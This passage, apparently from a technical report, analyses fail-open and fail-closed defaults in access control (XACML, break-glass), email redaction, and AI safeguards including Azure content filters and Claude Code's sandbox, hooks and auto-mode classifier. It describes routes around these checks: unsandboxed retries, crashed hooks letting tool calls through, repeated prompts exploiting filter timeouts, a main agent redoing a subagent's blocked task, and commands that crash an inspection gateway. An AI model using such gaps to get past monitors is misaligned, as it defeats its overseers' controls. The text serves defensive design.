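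Dent wondered why there was no "response biased" enforcement point, which would allow access exactly when the decision was Permit, whether or not it could meet the obligations. This would solve the puzzle, and it makes sense for obligations such as notifying someone. But in the case of the failed redaction, it would send the unredacted account number.

As the 2012 reply points out, XACML's decision point also cannot detect that the enforcement point could not comply. Its decision log, like Oathpost's, therefore can't show whether a redaction worked.

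### The dispute of 2004

The rule about unmet obligations caused an argument on the committee's mailing list in April 2004, while version 2.0 was in preparation. The draft required conforming enforcement points to deny access unless they could discharge every obligation. One of its examples allowed a physician to act on a patient's record "provided an email is sent to the patient".

In *Obligations rear their ugly head*, Polar Humenn wrote that his father had been in the operating room that weekend, and that he had hoped the hospital had not installed a conforming enforcement point. In his hypothetical case, such software would have refused the surgeons an earlier X-ray because the email system was down. The example in the current draft attaches the email obligation to writing to a record, but an administrator could also attach it to reading one. Humenn worried that somebody would do so without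 considering every enforcement point that used the policy.

Bill Parducci, another committee member, replied that a network failure or power cut could also block access, and no standard could prevent that. He wanted a policy to give the same result on any conforming system. Policy authors could choose not to use obligations, but an enforcement point that received one could not ignore it. He added that the committee had deliberately left open when an enforcement point must carry out an obligation. This partly answers Humenn, since the software could show the X-ray at once and queue the email. Tim Moses (2004), whose message includes Parducci's reply, thought people should often be able to override a refusal, perhaps with "some stronger accountability mechanism".

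The argument continued for over a week. Parducci accepted that an enforcement point without a usable Permit could ask other decision points or rephrase the request, but not that it could grant access. Humenn regarded an unmet obligation as an error that each organisation should handle by its own policy. He wrote that some systems must be "fail safe in such a way that people do not die", and gave two examples. If a woman is locked in a freezer, the software should let her out even if it cannot call the security desk. In an operating room, the software should permit access on an error and log it.

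Humenn (2004) also joked that his enforcement point could treat all obligations as strings of text, claim to understand them and throw them away. This is a real weakness because, without a confirmation step, nobody can tell from the decision point's records whether an enforcement point that claims to conform really does.

Both men applied one rule to all obligations, although obligations have different purposes. A redaction removes something harmful, so if it fails, the harm remains. An email to the patient only reports what the doctor did, and the hospital can send it the next day. By the threshold formula, the hospital should show the X-ray even if the email fails, because a late notice does little harm and withholding the X-ray may lead to a death. A policy author can now allow this by classing the notice as advice rather than an obligation, but has to foresee the problem when writing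 the policy.

On 15 April the committee postponed the discussion until its next face-to-face meeting, according to OASIS's minutes. Parducci (2004) had proposed that enforcement points should deny access unless the decision was Permit and they could meet its obligations. If a Deny came with obligations, they would deny access and make "best efforts" to discharge them. This rule would have avoided the puzzle about Deny.

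The published version 2.0 included both base and permit-biased enforcement points. Version 3.0 keeps Parducci's rule as the deny-biased kind, and Humenn's operating room can use the permit-biased kind. The 2026 draft still contains the email example and the sentence Humenn objected to, even though a permit-biased enforcement point would break the rule in that sentence. The section confused developers from the start. A reply on OASIS's developer list confirmed that a permit-biased enforcement point allows a request if it cannot interpret the obligations, and quoted another participant's advice to forget having read the section.

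### Breaking the glass

The override that Moses had in mind resembles the practice called "break-glass", after fire alarms with a glass cover that people have to break. Brucker and Petritsch (2009), in *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass*, describe its usual form. An administrator creates emergency accounts in advance and keeps the login details on a printed page or a smart card, sometimes in a glass cabinet. Somebody monitors the use of these accounts, reviews the logs and cleans up afterwards. One drawback is that anyone who steals the card can do everything the account allows.

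Brucker and Petritsch instead add emergency policies to the regular one. A policy p refines a policy p′, written p ⊑ p′, if

traces(p) ⊆ traces(p′)

where traces(p) is the set of all sequences of actions that p allows. This means that p is at least as strict as p′. An emergency policy is any policy, other than the regular one, that the regular policy refines, so it allows everything that people can normally do and something more. In one example, only the owner of a medical record can normally change or delete it, and a low emergency level lets every user read any record.

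Authorised staff can switch emergency levels on and off. For each request, the software tries the regular policy first and then the active emergency policies, starting with those closest to the regular one. It uses the first policy that allows the request, along with that policy's obligations. These may require the software to log the access for later review and to ask the user for confirmation. Before confirming, the user should learn what the regular policy forbids, why, and what the risks are.

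This only partly solves Humenn's problem. In Brucker and Petritsch's design, if the software can't meet all the obligations of the emergency policy, it must refuse access. If the hospital's log server and email system both failed, the surgeons still wouldn't get the X-ray. The obligations attached to an override should therefore depend on as few other systems as possible. For example, the software could write the log to the surgeon's own computer and copy it to the server later.

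Reviewing the logs deters people who expect their employer to identify them, which includes most hospital staff, but not a thief using someone else's account. It also can't undo a disclosure. For the email, an override is easiest to justify after a scan times out, because an employee can do the missing check by reading the text first. After a failed redaction, the confirmation screen should show the digits so the employee can see whether they are an account number. The AI assistant that wrote the email should not be able to confirm an override itself, since someone may be manipulating it.

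Emergency levels can also make a policy stricter. When this is needed, Brucker and Petritsch suggest that the software grant a request only if the regular policy allows it and no active emergency policy denies it. A company that suspected someone of causing timeouts could switch on a level that held every unscanned email.

### Between open and closed

Here are six alternatives to sending or holding the email, some of them variants of those two, roughly from least to most disruptive.

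| Response | After a timed-out scan | After a failed redaction |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Scan again once or twice | Redact again if the order is safe to repeat |
| Substitute | Use a second scanner | Delete the whole paragraph |
| Hold | Only if the scan is mandatory, the outage is long or the timeouts look deliberate | Yes, unless a substitute works |
| Ask a person | Too expensive for ordinary timeouts | Yes |
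| Continue with reduced function | During an outage, send only emails without attachments | Send a notice asking the customer to log in and read the message |
| Stop everything | Only during a serious attack | If the software can no longer hold emails reliably |

Retries should have a limit. Without one, emails waiting for a broken scanner are in effect held, even though nobody chose to hold them.

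A substitute for a failed step should not rely on the component that has just failed, and what it must provide depends on the failure. After a timed-out scan, the company needs another source of evidence. tianpan.co's *Build vs Buy for Guardrails*, a guide to safety filters for AI products, recommends storing recent results and reusing the verdict on an identical text if neither the policy nor the filter has changed. It also suggests a smaller classifier that the company runs itself. After a failed redaction, the company already has the evidence and needs another way to remove the digits, such as deleting the paragraph that contains them. If a customer sometimes has to write back for the missing information, that deletion might do a harm of 0.3 on the scale used earlier, compared with 0.9 for holding the email and 4.1 for sending it unchanged.

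The company could also apply a mitigation without knowing whether it needs one. After a timeout, it could blank out every long number in the email. If this caused a loss of 0.1 per email, it would not be worthwhile after an accidental timeout, where the expected loss from a leak is only 0.05. It would be well worth it if somebody was causing the timeouts deliberately, because a third of the unscanned emails would then contain an account number.

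A hold needs an owner and a time limit, or the email may sit in a folder that nobody reads. When the limit expires, the next step should depend on which failure caused the hold. The software can scan a held email again after a few hours, when the scanner may be working, but it should not release an email with a known account number just because time has passed.

People are most useful when a check finishes without settling the question. Bhavsar's *Implementing AI Guardrails*, an article for the software company Splunk, recommends human review for scores between 0.15 and 0.85, which includes the email that scored 0.49. The range should depend on the costs, like the earlier thresholds for having someone read an email. A score of 0.15 does not mean a 15% probability unless someone has checked the scores against real cases.

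Reduced function suits long failures. If the scanner is down for a day, the company might send only appointment reminders and other standard texts that are very unlikely to contain an account number. Stopping everything is the last resort, and it requires a safe state, which an email server has but Humenn's operating room does not.

### Two meanings of "redaction failure"

Practitioners disagree about whether filters that redact personal data should fail open or closed. According to tianpan.co, a filter that removes obvious personal data from a model's output "can probably fail open", with a log entry and a later retry, because a missed redaction is annoying but recoverable. Bhavsar lists personal data redaction among the safety-critical filters that should fail closed.

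Part of the disagreement is about how much harm a failure does. If a company keeps chat transcripts in its own database, it can redact them ten minutes later with little harm, but it can't redact an email that has already reached the wrong customer.

The phrase "redaction failure" adds to the confusion. Many products find and remove personal data in a single call to one service. Both authors discuss what to do when such a service times out or returns an error. It may then be unclear whether the text contained personal data, which makes the check inconclusive. Neither discusses a service that finds an account number and then fails to remove it, so their advice doesn't settle what to do after a confirmed failure.

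The categories in Bhavsar's table overlap easily. Bhavsar advises failing closed when a filter times out and safety is at stake, but failing open and raising an alert when a filter takes longer than 200 milliseconds. A redaction filter that exceeds its time limit fits both cases.

A service that reports both kinds of failure with the same error code makes it impossible to respond to them differently. Suppose that of 100,000 emails, 100 fail during the scan and about 11 fail during the redaction. On the earlier figures, about one of these 111 emails contains an account number, and it is most likely among the 11. With H = 50, the company's choices cost

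- 50 for sending all 111;
- 110 for holding all 111;
- 15 for sending the 100 and holding the 11.

The third choice is available only if the error code shows which step failed. Adding a second error code would therefore save this company more than choosing the better of the two single defaults.

### A procedure with time limits

The following procedure puts these rules together for the email software. The time limits are only examples.

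```
handle(email):
    hold(email)                       # nothing leaves before release()
    result = scan(email, limit 2 s)
    if result is INCONCLUSIVE:
        result = backup_scan(email, limit 5 s)

    if result is CLEAN:
        release(email)

    else if result is INCONCLUSIVE:
        record_unscanned(email)
        if scan_is_mandatory or timeouts_look_unusual or weekly_quota_used:
            ask_person(email, limit 4 h; if no answer, scan again)
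        else:
            release(email)

    else:                             # the scan found an account number
        for fix in (redact, delete_paragraph):
            copy = fix(email, limit 5 s)
            if copy exists and scan(copy, limit 2 s) is CLEAN:
                release(copy)
                return
        raise_alarm(email)
        ask_person(email, limit 4 h; if no answer, keep holding)

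every 60 s:
    if the mail server has sent anything without a release record:
        stop_outgoing_mail()
```

The procedure scans emails at two points, and the default after a timeout depends on what the company already knows. If the scan of the original email times out and the backup scanner gives no result, the software normally sends the email. If the scan of the redacted copy times out, the software does not send that copy, because the redaction is unconfirmed.

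Each fix produces a new copy, and the software sends exactly the copy it scanned. If a redaction service returns its copy after the time limit, the software discards it. The automatic steps take at most 21 seconds, after which the software has either sent the email or left it for a person to deal with.

The first step holds the email, so a crash at any later point before the release leaves it unsent. The check at the end covers emails that get out without passing through the procedure. It can't recall an email that has already gone out, but it limits the number that follow.

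The rule for unusual timeouts needs a numerical threshold. If 0.1% of emails normally time out and the company sends 5,000 a day, it should expect about five timeouts a day. Twenty would be a good reason to switch to the stricter rule. A patient thief could stay below this limit by sending one or two emails a day, so the company also needs someone to read a sample of the unscanned emails.

### Testing by injecting faults

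Most of this code runs only when something goes wrong, so the company should cause failures on purpose. A test program can sit between the email software and the services it calls, and delay, drop or change their replies. The testers send emails with made-up account numbers to their own mailbox and check what arrives.

| Injected fault | What should arrive |
|---|---|
| Both scanners time out on one email | The original email, with an entry in the record of unscanned emails |
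| Both scanners time out on 100 emails in an hour | The first few emails, and none after the stricter rule takes effect |
| The redaction step returns an error | A copy without the paragraph |
| The redaction step reports success but changes nothing | A copy without the paragraph |
| The redaction step replies after six seconds | A copy without the paragraph |
| Both fixes fail | Nothing, and an alarm |
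| The email software crashes during the redaction | Nothing until it restarts, and then one copy |
| A test email bypasses the email software | That email, after which outgoing mail stops within about a minute |

The testers should also combine faults, because a fallback can fail at the same time as the component it replaces. These eight faults form 28 pairs, although some make little sense. One of the most useful pairs is a failed redaction followed by a timeout when the software scans the copy. Software that uses one timeout rule everywhere would send the account number.

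One successful run shows little about failures that depend on timing. If the software leaked the number in 1% of such cases, 300 runs would have a 95% chance of revealing the leak. The company should also repeat the tests after every update and at regular intervals, because a broken fallback may go unnoticed until the next test.

A company that uses XACML can test its enforcement point with a fake decision point that sends each of the replies in the earlier table. For example, the fake decision point can send a Permit with an obligation called "xyz", which no enforcement point should recognise. A base or deny-biased enforcement point should refuse access in response. If it grants access, it probably ignores obligations altogether.

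Injected faults cover only the failures testers have thought of. Unusual integer inputs let tool calls bypass Oathpost's decision point, though no component had crashed or timed out. Testers should therefore vary the emails too, with huge attachments, rare character encodings and account numbers split across two lines.

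## AI services and agents: refusals, tool-call blocks and sandboxes

Companies that sell AI models and agents face the same choices as the company with the email scanner. A filter that checks a model's answers can be down, a script that vets an agent's commands can crash, and the sandbox around those commands can fail to start. Vendors often change how their software responds to these failures, so any statement about these defaults needs a date.

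### When the content filter is down

Microsoft sells access to AI models, including OpenAI's, through its cloud service Azure. A filter made up of several classifiers checks both the user's prompt and the model's answer for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates the severity of what it finds. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes what an application received in each case as of April 2026.

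| What happened | HTTP status | Stated reason the answer ended | What the application receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter found the prompt harmful | 400 (error) | None | An error message |
| The filter found the answer harmful | 200 (success) | "content_filter" | No text, or only the part sent before the filter acted |
| The filter found nothing | 200 | "stop" or "length" | The full answer |
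| The filter was down or too slow | 200 | An ordinary one, such as "length" | The full answer and an error object |

The last row describes an inconclusive check that fails open. The reply differs from a filtered one only in the error object, whose message is "The contents are not filtered". A program that reads only the status code and finish reason will treat an unchecked answer as a checked one. Microsoft advises developers to look for the error object.

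The developer can therefore choose a different default. An application that receives the whole answer at once can withhold it before anyone reads it. Withholding it would make sense for a children's homework helper, but probably not for a tool that summarises invoices.

Microsoft's *Content filtering* already described the same default behaviour in October 2024, but it called the object that holds the error "content_filter_result", while the 2026 version calls it "content_filter_results". A program that looks for the wrong name will never find an error, and its developer may not notice for months because the filter rarely fails. A test with a fake reply would reveal the mistake only if the tester copied the name from a real reply and not from the program.

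When the filter is down, the model may still refuse a harmful request because of its training. Microsoft also monitors the service for signs of misuse, but monitoring may reveal a harmful answer only after the user has read it.

Someone who wants a harmful answer can also keep trying. Suppose the filter randomly misses its deadline on one answer in 10,000, and a user has a prompt that passes the filter but leads to an answer the filter would block. One attempt has a 0.01% chance of getting through, but a program that sends the prompt 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one unfiltered answer. Limiting how often a user can trigger the filter would make the lenient default much safer.

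### Stopping an answer too late

Many applications show an answer while the model is still writing it. In this case, Microsoft's service sends the text in segments and stops when the filter detects something harmful. Developers can also choose an asynchronous filter, which checks the text without delaying it. Microsoft then guarantees only that the filter will send a signal within about 1,000 characters of the harmful passage.

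A thousand characters is about 170 English words, and an account number has fewer than 20 characters. Even if the filter works correctly and the stream stops, the user has already read the passage. This looks like a successful block in a log. The application can delete the text from the screen, but it can't recover a copy that the user or another program has made.

A developer could avoid this by holding back the latest 1,000 characters or so and showing them only when the window has passed without a signal. If the model writes 400 characters a second, the user waits about two and a half seconds longer for the first words. In Basin and colleagues' terms, the application would replace a rule it can only observe ("stop soon after the harm") with one it can enforce ("show nothing until the window has passed"). But the developer chose the asynchronous filter for its speed, and the delay gives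 up most of that.

The delay can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over AI output, but this promise may not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected only after it has been output. A customer who chooses the faster mode may therefore have to pay some of the legal costs when a block comes late.

### A weaker model instead of a refusal

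A service can also respond to a flagged request by giving it to a less capable model. Claude Fable 5's safeguards did this with some requests when Anthropic launched the model in June 2026, according to the company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*.

The threshold calculation shows when this is better than a refusal. Suppose 5% of flagged requests are harmful. A harmful answer does 50 units of harm if it comes from the strong model and 5 if it comes from the weak one. Refusing a harmless request costs 1, and answering it with the weak model costs 0.2. The average costs are then

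- 2.5 for letting the strong model answer;
- 0.95 for refusing;
- 0.44 for using the weak model.

Refusing is better if a harmful answer from the weaker model does more than about 15 units of harm. The provider therefore needs evidence that the weaker model is less dangerous for the kind of request in question, not just less capable on average.

Unlike a refusal, this mitigation can fail because the other model is unavailable. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to fail closed in this case, refusing a flagged request if the user's or organisation's settings allowed only an older version of the Opus model, or none. Anthropic announced in its release notes on 30 October 2026 that Claude Code would instead retry such requests on a second substitute model.

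Two changes in the following week concerned subagents, helper agents that the main agent starts for part of a task. Users can set Claude Code to ask them each time before it switches models. Since 4 November, when a subagent's request is flagged under that setting, the subagent stops instead of switching. This is a sensible default for a helper working in the background, where nobody may be available to answer.

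On 6 November, Anthropic changed the instructions that Claude Code gives the main agent after safeguards stop a subagent. Previously, Claude Code instructed the main agent to do the work itself, so the software's own recovery routine could undo the block unless the safeguards flagged the task again. The main agent is now instructed to try again with a narrower prompt or inform the user.

### A sandbox that cannot start

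Claude Code runs shell commands on the user's computer, for example to test a program or move files. Its sandbox, which the operating system enforces, limits which files these commands can change and which websites they can reach. The user has to switch it on. The sandbox works on macOS without extra software but needs two extra packages on Linux. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, a Linux environment that runs within Windows.

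As of October 2026, if a user had switched on the sandbox but it could not start, Claude Code ran commands without it. The failIfUnavailable setting makes Claude Code exit at startup instead. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described the same default in May 2026, but said that Claude Code warned the user first. It recommended failIfUnavailable for organisations that require sandboxing "as a security gate".

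This looks like a confirmed failure that the software treats as uncertainty. The user has chosen a mitigation, and Claude Code's startup check has found that it is not in place. But the sandbox applies to every command, not just those the user has reason to suspect, and nearly all commands are harmless. So although the failure is as certain as a failed redaction, the probability of harm is close to the base rate, as it is after an accidental scanner timeout.

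Suppose one command in 100,000 would do damage that the sandbox would have prevented, and that not running a command loses the developer one minute. Running a command without the sandbox is then the better choice unless the damage would be worse than losing about 100,000 minutes of work, or roughly 200 working days. A developer with good backups might lose a day, but a leaked password to a customer database could do a company much more harm than losing 200 working days.

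The calculation changes if the developer can repair the sandbox. Installing a missing Linux package might take five minutes, and the sandbox then protects every later command. If the developer runs 10,000 more commands without it, the chance that one of them does damage is about 10%, so installing the package is worthwhile if the damage would be worse than losing about 50 minutes. A developer on Windows has to move Claude Code into WSL2, which may take much longer. The default is therefore easier to defend on Windows than on a Linux machine that lacks a package, although Claude Code uses the same default in both cases.

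The lenient default on a developer's own machine has other support. A person is usually present to see a warning, and Claude Code's permission rules still apply. One mode skips the usual approval request, but only for commands that run inside the sandbox, so without the sandbox those commands should need approval again.

Approval prompts offer weaker protection than they seem to. Anthropic gives "approval fatigue" as a reason for having a sandbox, since people who approve one command after another pay less attention to each. Users can also write rules that approve certain commands in advance, and a mode called bypassPermissions skips most requests for approval. If an agent works overnight in that mode and the sandbox doesn't start, there is very little to stop a harmful command from running on the machine.

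### When the agent leaves the sandbox

A sandbox that works can also lose its effect. If it stops a command from reaching a website, for example, the agent may try the command again outside the sandbox. What happened next in October 2026 depended on the permission mode:

- in the manual mode, Claude Code asked the user;
- in auto mode, a separate classifier model reviewed the command;
- in a mode called dontAsk, Claude Code refused the retry;
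- in bypassPermissions, the command ran without any request for approval.

A rule that approves all uses of a program, such as the download tool curl, also approves a retry outside the sandbox. The person who wrote the rule may have assumed the sandbox would contain whatever curl did.

Users can forbid these retries by setting allowUnsandboxedCommands to "false". This setting has no effect when the sandbox fails to start, and failIfUnavailable has no effect on retries. An organisation that wants the sandbox to contain the agent's commands needs both settings, and also has to control the list of commands that may always run outside it.

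The project the agent is working on can also contain settings, and may come from a stranger. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project could allow unsandboxed retries even if the user had forbidden them in their own settings. The user's setting now takes precedence. If an administrator forbids unsandboxed retries, Claude Code also ignores several other settings that a project could use to loosen the sandbox.

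### Cursor's fallback

In early 2026, Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, fell back to a command allowlist when its sandbox was unavailable. Several Mac users reported seeing the message in the command-line version, in the Cursor forum thread *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied that this was a known issue and that the allowlist should still work for approving commands, but without full isolation.

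An allowlist names the commands an agent may run without approval, but unlike a sandbox, it does not limit what a command can do once it is running. If "npm test" is on the list, the agent can run the project's tests, which are programs that could delete files or send them elsewhere. An allowlist is therefore a reasonable substitute for a sandbox when the risk is that the agent picks the wrong command, but a poor one when the project may contain malicious code.

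One user stopped seeing the error message after restarting the terminal program. The user doubted that the sandbox was working, so they asked the agent to write a line to a file in their home directory, outside the project. They chose to run the command in the sandbox, and it created the file. Either the sandbox was off or its rules allowed the write. The absence of the error message had not confirmed that the sandbox was working, and the test gave the user a reason to doubt that it was.

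Anthropic recommends a similar test for Claude Code, in which the user asks the agent to create a file called sandbox-probe in the home directory and checks whether the attempt fails. The request has to go through the agent because commands that users type themselves usually run outside the sandbox.

### Hiding passwords from commands

Claude Code's sandbox has a masking feature, similar to redaction, that users can apply to files containing a password or access key. On Linux, commands in the sandbox read a copy of the masked file with a placeholder where the secret was. When a command sends a request to an approved website, a proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real secret.

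The user can supply a search pattern to mark which part of the file is the secret. As of October 2026, two things that can go wrong had different defaults:

- If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code skips the file and commands can read the original.
- If Claude Code can't mask the file safely, for example because it is larger than 8 MiB or is not ordinary text, commands can't read the file at all.

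When a pattern has no match, it is unclear whether the file contains a secret, so the software fails open. If masking fails, the software falls back on a stronger intervention. The email company chose the same two defaults for its timed-out scan and failed redaction.

The lenient half is harder to justify here than in the email case. Few emails contain an account number, but people usually list a file for masking because they expect it to contain a secret. Suppose 95% of listed files contain one and the pattern misses a tenth of those. A file with no match then still has about a two-thirds chance of containing a secret. Anthropic recommends the default for secrets that may legitimately be absent. If the pattern might miss a secret, it recommends a stricter setting that blocks the file.

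The proxy also fails if nobody has configured it to decrypt requests, which it must do to insert the secret. The placeholder then reaches the website unchanged and the login fails, but the secret stays hidden.

### Hooks that crash and hooks that block

Programmers can add their own checks to Claude Code with hooks, which are scripts or other handlers that run automatically at certain points, such as before the agent uses a tool. A hook script can inspect the proposed command and return an exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. By convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure.

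Claude Code uses the codes differently. As of late November 2026, Anthropic's *Hooks reference* gives the following rules for scripts that run before a tool call. The last column applies if the user has set the onFailure option to "block".

| What the script does | By default | With onFailure set to "block" |
|---|---|---|
| Exits with 0 and prints nothing | The usual permission rules decide | The same |
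| Exits with 2 | Claude Code blocks the call | The same |
| Exits with 0 and prints a valid denial | Claude Code blocks the call | The same |
| Exits with 1 and prints nothing | The call continues, with an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Cannot start | The call continues, with an error notice | Claude Code blocks the call |
| Takes longer than its time limit, ten minutes by default | The call continues | Claude Code blocks the call |

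In Claude Code, a script blocks a tool call by exiting with code 2, whereas a crash leaves the check inconclusive. Many programmers who didn't know this would exit with 1 to refuse a command, because it is the usual code for failure, but Claude Code would then let the call continue. Anthropic warns about this and tells authors to use 2 to enforce a policy.

The permission rules still apply after a hook crashes, so a person may have to approve the command. But a company that wrote the hook to forbid something its permission rules allow then has no protection against it. Anthropic calls the filters that decide when a hook runs "best-effort" and recommends the permission system for firm prohibitions.

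Crashes can also happen repeatedly. Aident's *Claude Code Hook Exit 127*, a software vendor's blog post, describes a GitHub report in which eleven hooks failed 6,865 times in a single session because the project's path contained a space and the shell could not find the scripts. The tool calls went ahead, although the scripts worked when run by hand. The post is second-hand evidence, but the behaviour it describes matches Anthropic's documentation. As in a long scanner outage, each unchecked command adds to the risk.

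The onFailure option requires version 2.1.295 or later. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added it for callbacks, which are hooks that developers build into their own programs. The option has no effect when a wrong filter keeps a hook from running, because Claude Code then has no failure to report. For example, the filter "mcp__memory" matches none of the tools of a server called "memory", although it looks as if it should cover them all.

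The default can also depend on unrelated software. On a Windows computer without Git Bash, which runs Linux-style scripts, a failed hook may block the call even if nobody has set onFailure. If someone later installs Git for Windows, which includes Git Bash, the same hook will let the call through when it fails. A company that relies on the stricter behaviour should set onFailure explicitly.

### Blocks that Claude Code ignores

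A hook's decision can also have no effect. A script that runs after a tool call can exit with code 2, but the tool has already run, so Claude Code only passes the script's message to the agent.

Claude Code can run a hook when a tool call needs permission. If the hook's script exits with code 2, the usual way to refuse, Claude Code ignores it and the permission request continues as usual. To deny the request, the script has to print a denial in a particular format. Claude Code also denies the request if the script crashes and the user has set onFailure to "block", so a crash can block a tool call when exit code 2 would not.

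Timing causes a similar problem. A script may start a second process to make the decision and then exit without waiting for it. If that process prints a denial after Claude Code has stopped reading the script's output, the tool call goes ahead, though the company's own log may show the denial. If a script instead prints an approval and leaves a background process attached to its output, Claude Code treats that output as unreliable and blocks the call.

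Hooks can also change a command before it runs, for example to remove an access key. Since version 2.1.314, a hook written for Claude Code's main shell tool, Bash, also runs on commands from another tool, Monitor. The hook can refuse those commands, but Claude Code ignores any changes it makes to them. A hook that removes keys would therefore work in Bash but silently fail in Monitor. Naming both tools in the hook's filter could solve this.

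### When nothing else is left to decide

Claude Code's auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one, has a stricter default than hooks. Claude Code can deny a tool call if the classifier returns no verdict. For users who had turned off certain data connections to Anthropic, it used to fall back on a built-in classifier when Anthropic's server could not check a call. Since 6 November 2026, it has instead asked the user or denied the call, unless the user has chosen to keep the old behaviour. The change does not apply to customers who use the models through certain cloud providers.

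A crashed hook and a classifier that returns no answer are both inconclusive checks, but their defaults differ, probably because of what safeguards remain after each failure. A hook adds a check to the normal permission rules, which still apply if the hook crashes. In auto mode, the classifier largely replaces the person who would have approved the action, so letting the call continue would often mean that nobody had reviewed it.

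Asking a person to approve a call works only if someone is there to respond. Since 6 November, users have been able to make Claude Code deny any call that would otherwise wait for approval, so that an unattended agent can continue with the rest of its task. On 3 November, Anthropic added a notice that appears when the classifier gives no answer about a subagent's call. Before then, the main view showed nothing about this, so users could not easily tell why the subagent had made no progress.

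### Three settings in DefenseClaw

DefenseClaw, a Cisco security product, connects hooks in agents such as Claude Code to a gateway, a separate program that inspects prompts and tool calls. In May 2026, Cisco's *Fail modes* said that three DefenseClaw settings use "fail open" or "fail closed" in different senses.

| Setting | When it applies | Default |
|---|---|---|
| hook_fail_mode | The gateway rejects the hook's request, or sends a reply that is malformed or has no "action" field | Allow, with a warning and a log entry |
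| DEFENSECLAW_STRICT_AVAILABILITY | The hook can't reach the gateway, or the gateway reports an internal error | Allow, with a warning |
| DEFENSECLAW_FAIL_MODE | The same cases as hook_fail_mode, but only for agents started from one terminal session | Use hook_fail_mode |

Cisco treats an unreachable gateway differently from a nonsensical reply because they have different causes. An unreachable gateway is often restarting, and Cisco prefers a short gap in inspection to a developer's tool that stops working. A nonsensical reply probably means the system is misconfigured, and blocking makes the mistake "impossible to ignore".

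Despite this reasoning, the default in both cases is to allow the action. Cisco recommends blocking on nonsensical replies for strict production systems, and blocking on both kinds of failure only for regulated systems that serve several customers and can't miss an inspection. An agent with both blocking settings stops even when the gateway briefly restarts, so Cisco advises operators to make sure someone is alerted at once.

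These checks are all inconclusive, but when a reply has no "action" field, the gateway may have found a dangerous command and lost the instruction to block it because of a bug. Harm may therefore be more likely after such a reply than after a restart, which is a better reason for stricter treatment than the wish to draw attention to a mistake.

If a command crashes the gateway's inspection and the gateway reports an internal error, DefenseClaw treats this as an availability problem. A production system with Cisco's "strict" settings would then allow the command, because those settings block commands after a nonsensical reply but not after an availability problem. An attacker who found such a command could use it to avoid inspection. Treating an internal error like a nonsensical reply would be safer, at least when the gateway is still answering other requests.

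DefenseClaw also has older settings, such as claude_code.fail_mode, that default to "closed". Users can still edit them, but they have no effect on the hooks. An administrator who looks only at these settings will believe that failures block the agent, when by default they don't. Disconnecting the gateway and asking the agent to run a harmless command would reveal the mistake.

Even the strictest DefenseClaw settings depend on Claude Code. They work because the hook script exits with code 2 when it can't get a usable answer. If somebody moves or deletes the script, Claude Code's default lets the call continue. A company that can't accept a missed inspection therefore also has to set onFailure to "block" in Claude Code.

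## Data-loss prevention and redaction

Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive information in emails, files and chats and tries to keep it from leaving an organisation. The email scanner in the running example is a simple version. DLP software usually works in four steps:

1. It extracts the text from an email and its attachments, or from a file.
2. Classifiers search the text for patterns such as card numbers, or compare it with a list of the organisation's own records.
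3. The software compares the results with an administrator's rules, such as "contains a card number and is going to someone outside the company".
4. If a rule matches, the software blocks the email, encrypts it, redacts it or only logs it.

An error in either of the first two steps leaves the check inconclusive. An error in the fourth step means that a mitigation has failed, because a rule has already matched by then.

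Purview is Microsoft's data-loss prevention product. According to Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, it can block, encrypt or quarantine a message in Exchange, Microsoft's email system, but it cannot delete an account number from the message's text. A company that wants redaction has to do it elsewhere, before the email reaches Exchange. Purview can also request approval from the sender's manager, and it then waits for the answer before applying any other rule.

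### Unscanned and partly scanned files

Purview has one condition for files it couldn't scan and another for files it didn't finish scanning. The details differ between employees' computers and Exchange Online, the cloud version of Exchange.

| Condition | On a computer | In Exchange Online, with an option introduced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Couldn't be scanned | The text extraction hit a temporary error, the file has a password, or it is larger than 64 MB (256 MB if compressed) | The text extraction failed, or the classification failed because of a timeout, throttling or another error |
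| Didn't complete scanning | The scan stopped partway, usually because the file contained more than 4 MB of text | The software extracted only part of the text, or some classifiers worked and others failed |

Throttling means that a service limits how much work it accepts, typically when it is busy.

The last cell covers two different gaps. In the first, the classifier for card numbers finishes and finds none, but the one for customer records times out, so the company is missing a result only for customer records. In the second, the software extracts only part of the text, so no classifier has checked the rest for any kind of information.

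A partial scan that finds nothing is still some evidence that a file is safe. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of the account numbers in the text it reads, but reads only the first 4 MB of a 10 MB file. If an account number is equally likely to be anywhere in the file, the scanner would find it 36% of the time. A clean result therefore lowers the probability of harm by about a third, compared with about nine-tenths for a full scan. This assumes that nobody has deliberately placed the numbers beyond the 4 MB limit. Because someone could, there is reason to treat very long files more strictly than ordinary timeouts.

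### Scan failures in Exchange Online

Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Purview would be able to detect timeouts, throttling and other scan errors in Exchange Online. The feature is off unless an administrator turns it on for the whole organisation. Microsoft warned that alerts might then increase, because Purview would report failures it had previously missed. Before this feature, an email whose classification had timed out was presumably handled as if it contained nothing sensitive.

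Microsoft's product roadmap listed the feature as launched by mid-August. A separate entry for US government clouds was still marked "in development" on 1 September.

The announcement includes an example of how to order the rules.

| Order | Condition | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contains a credit card number | Block |
| 2 | Contains an account number | Block |
| 3 | Matches the organisation's own records | Block |
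| 4 | Couldn't be scanned, because of a timeout | Audit |
| 5 | Didn't complete scanning, because of throttling | Audit |
| 6 | Couldn't be scanned, because of another error | Audit |

"Audit" means that Purview records the event and lets the email go out. The example fails open when a check is inconclusive and blocks the email when a check finds something. None of the six rules covers a failed mitigation, where Purview issues a block but the email goes out anyway.

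The content rules come first because the scan-failure conditions check only classifiers that have already run. At the top of the list, those conditions would detect few or no failures. If an email contains a card number and another classifier fails on it, rule 1 blocks the email and ends all further processing. Rules 4 to 6 therefore never record the failure, so the log will understate how often scans fail.

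An administrator who copies the example will miss some failures, because it covers only three of the six combinations of two conditions and three error types. It would need three more rules, one for emails that Purview couldn't scan at all because of throttling and two for partial scans that ended in a timeout or another error.

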